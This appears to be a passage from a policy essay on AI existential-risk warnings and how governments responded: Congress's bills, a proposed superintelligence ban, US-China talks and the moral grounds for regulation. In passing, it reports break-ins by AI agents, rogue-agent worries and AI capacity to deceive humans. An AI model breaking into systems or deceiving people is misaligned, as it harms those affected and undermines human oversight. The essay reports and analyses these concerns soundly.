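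The corrections matter because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of 69 tests would look significant at the usual 5 percent level by chance alone. The fall of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction in these results, but it just missed significance after correction and did not appear again in the larger third experiment. People thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

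Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones. Extinction would presumably matter more than job losses, so some may have rated its impact lower because they did not expect it to happen.

The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or fake news. They are weaker evidence about institutions, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, because they did not measure funding, expertise or regulators' attention. A survey respondent can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, but a legislature has a limited number of days in session. In September 2026, for example, the House of Representatives had just four left before the elections.

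*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes, step by step, critics' "distraction argument" that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which in turn draw attention away from present harms. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the talk of extinction, and more investment need not make anyone neglect present harms.

### What followed the statements of 2023

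Heads of government began to discuss superintelligence openly in 2023. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, spoke of a threat from "superintelligent" AI, and President Biden described an Oval Office discussion about whether AI could overtake human thinking. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in a declaration signed at Bletchley Park in England. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models.

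Governments were already working on AI when the Center for AI Safety published its statement on 30 May 2023, so the statement cannot have prompted them to start. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic six days earlier, and the joint statement from that meeting mentioned existential threats. The European Union had proposed its AI law in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The warnings more plausibly affected the agenda of Sunak's Bletchley summit than whether governments acted at all.

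The effect also partly faded. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though the Lords could not rule out a catastrophe. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

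Matt O'Shaughnessy, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023) that governments had been listening to the wrong people, and that attention to superintelligence takes time and money from familiar problems such as privacy and civil rights. He pointed out that the voluntary commitments the White House had negotiated with AI companies applied only to models more powerful than any yet built, so the companies had promised little about products already on the market. He also warned that people who expect superintelligence soon may accept policies with serious downsides, such as harsher restrictions on China, and that treating AI as a security matter moves decisions into forums that exclude civil rights groups and poorer countries.

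His technical doubts have held up poorly. He wrote that scientific discoveries supposedly made by AI really belonged to the scientists who had set up the problems, but that is hard to say of the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026. Later events fit his worry about forums better. In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". According to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026), the Director of National Intelligence would lead it, with Vance and the Treasury secretary as members.

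The diversion of effort that O'Shaughnessy feared is harder to find. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* describes pending bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches. Some rules would also reduce both small and large harms, since a company that must pay for the harm its AI does to third parties has a reason to prevent both.

### Congress after the alarm

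Members of Congress reacted within days of Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) counted dozens of members calling for urgent action, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans. One Republican wanted a special session, and a Democratic senator proposed a select committee on AI. Some scorn remained, with a senior Democrat saying anonymously that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

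The Republican leaders who controlled Congress showed no hurry. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reports that the Speaker scheduled a narrow bill on data centres instead, and that Trump said he had no such concerns. By 16 September, Everett and Gold considered the chance of a law before the November elections essentially gone (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

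Much of what looked like a response to Coxon had started earlier. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran already had a bill requiring AI developers to build in an off switch. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of AI bills, far more than anyone could have drafted in the six days since the resignation. The summer's break-ins by AI agents would have worried legislators anyway.

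The alarm probably sped up the proposal by Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, which they announced within days and published on 23 September. It may also have made later bills stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills under discussion in early December that would all let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let a federal agency limit how fast models improve. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and Congress had not passed any of the bills.

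Hashim and colleagues see a change from vague statements to serious legal text within a few months. Fear was only one cause. AI had also become an election issue in the meantime, and many voters were worried about their jobs and electricity bills. By December the administration had also given developers until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors, even though the president dismissed the danger.

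### Washington, Beijing and a change of name

President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. At the end of the visit, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) links the agreement to weeks of growing calls for regulation.

The alarm may have made both sides keener to announce something, but they were already moving in this direction. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. On 2 September, six days before Coxon resigned, the head of an AI safety group published an article urging Trump and Xi to make a deal on AI. State visits also take longer than two weeks to arrange. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls November's meeting the "next round", which suggests China saw the dialogue as a continuation.

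The Chinese text calls the technology AI, while the American text calls it "Super Intelligence (SI)". Trump had told the United Nations that week that the word "artificial" makes AI "sound fake". On 29 September he signed an order to replace the term, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as the start of an era of super intelligence. A word that researchers had avoided for fear of ridicule became the American government's preferred name for any AI, including an ordinary chatbot. This removes the stigma but makes the word less useful, because an official who uses it may be referring to ordinary software, such as a program that sorts tax forms.

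### Does any law rest on a moral objection?

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that a bill from Sanders and Casar would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. Because of the "or", the bill would forbid even a harmless superintelligence, which is what someone who thinks such a machine is wrong in itself would want.

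The sponsors of the proposed U.S. ban on AI "superintelligence" defended it entirely on grounds of danger and control. Sanders compared the possible disaster to Chernobyl or a pandemic, and said it was irresponsible to let companies continue if their leaders admit they are losing control. Casar was excited about medical breakthroughs. Violators could face 20 years in prison, and Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* notes that this resembles the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

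Dozens of countries have banned human cloning, though nobody has cloned a human being, which contradicts the claim in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." But such a ban is harder to write, because its drafters must guess what the technology will look like. This bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans, which chatbots on sale today arguably have.

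Some official texts on AI rest on moral objections to particular uses of the technology rather than to building it. The European Union's AI law bans scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and it justifies its bans partly on the ground of human dignity. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics says that, as a rule, people should not hand life and death decisions to AI systems. A 2024 Utah law denies legal personhood to AI, along with animals and bodies of water, and so protects the line between persons and things that Massimiliano Simons describes. No law appears to forbid building a superintelligence on the ground that people have no right to make one.

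Officials have good reasons to turn moral objections into questions of risk, as the American commission did in *Splicing Life*. People who disagree about God or human nature can still agree on preventing deaths, and so can the governments of the United States and China. A regulator can test whether an AI model helps someone design a pathogen, but not whether its makers have overstepped the proper role of human beings. Legislators can also compromise on risk by negotiating a safety threshold or a waiting period. An American law openly based on God's will would invite a court challenge.

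Part of the moral objection to AI is lost when it is turned into safety rules. If a superintelligence passed every safety test, the roughly one in four Americans who say it is wrong to create AI at all would have no legal ground left to object. But safety rules can still address parts of their complaint. Casar said that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". His bill would require government approval before a company releases an advanced system to the public. He presented this as a safety measure, but it would also take the final decision away from the company, which is what many people who say the builders are playing God have been asking for.
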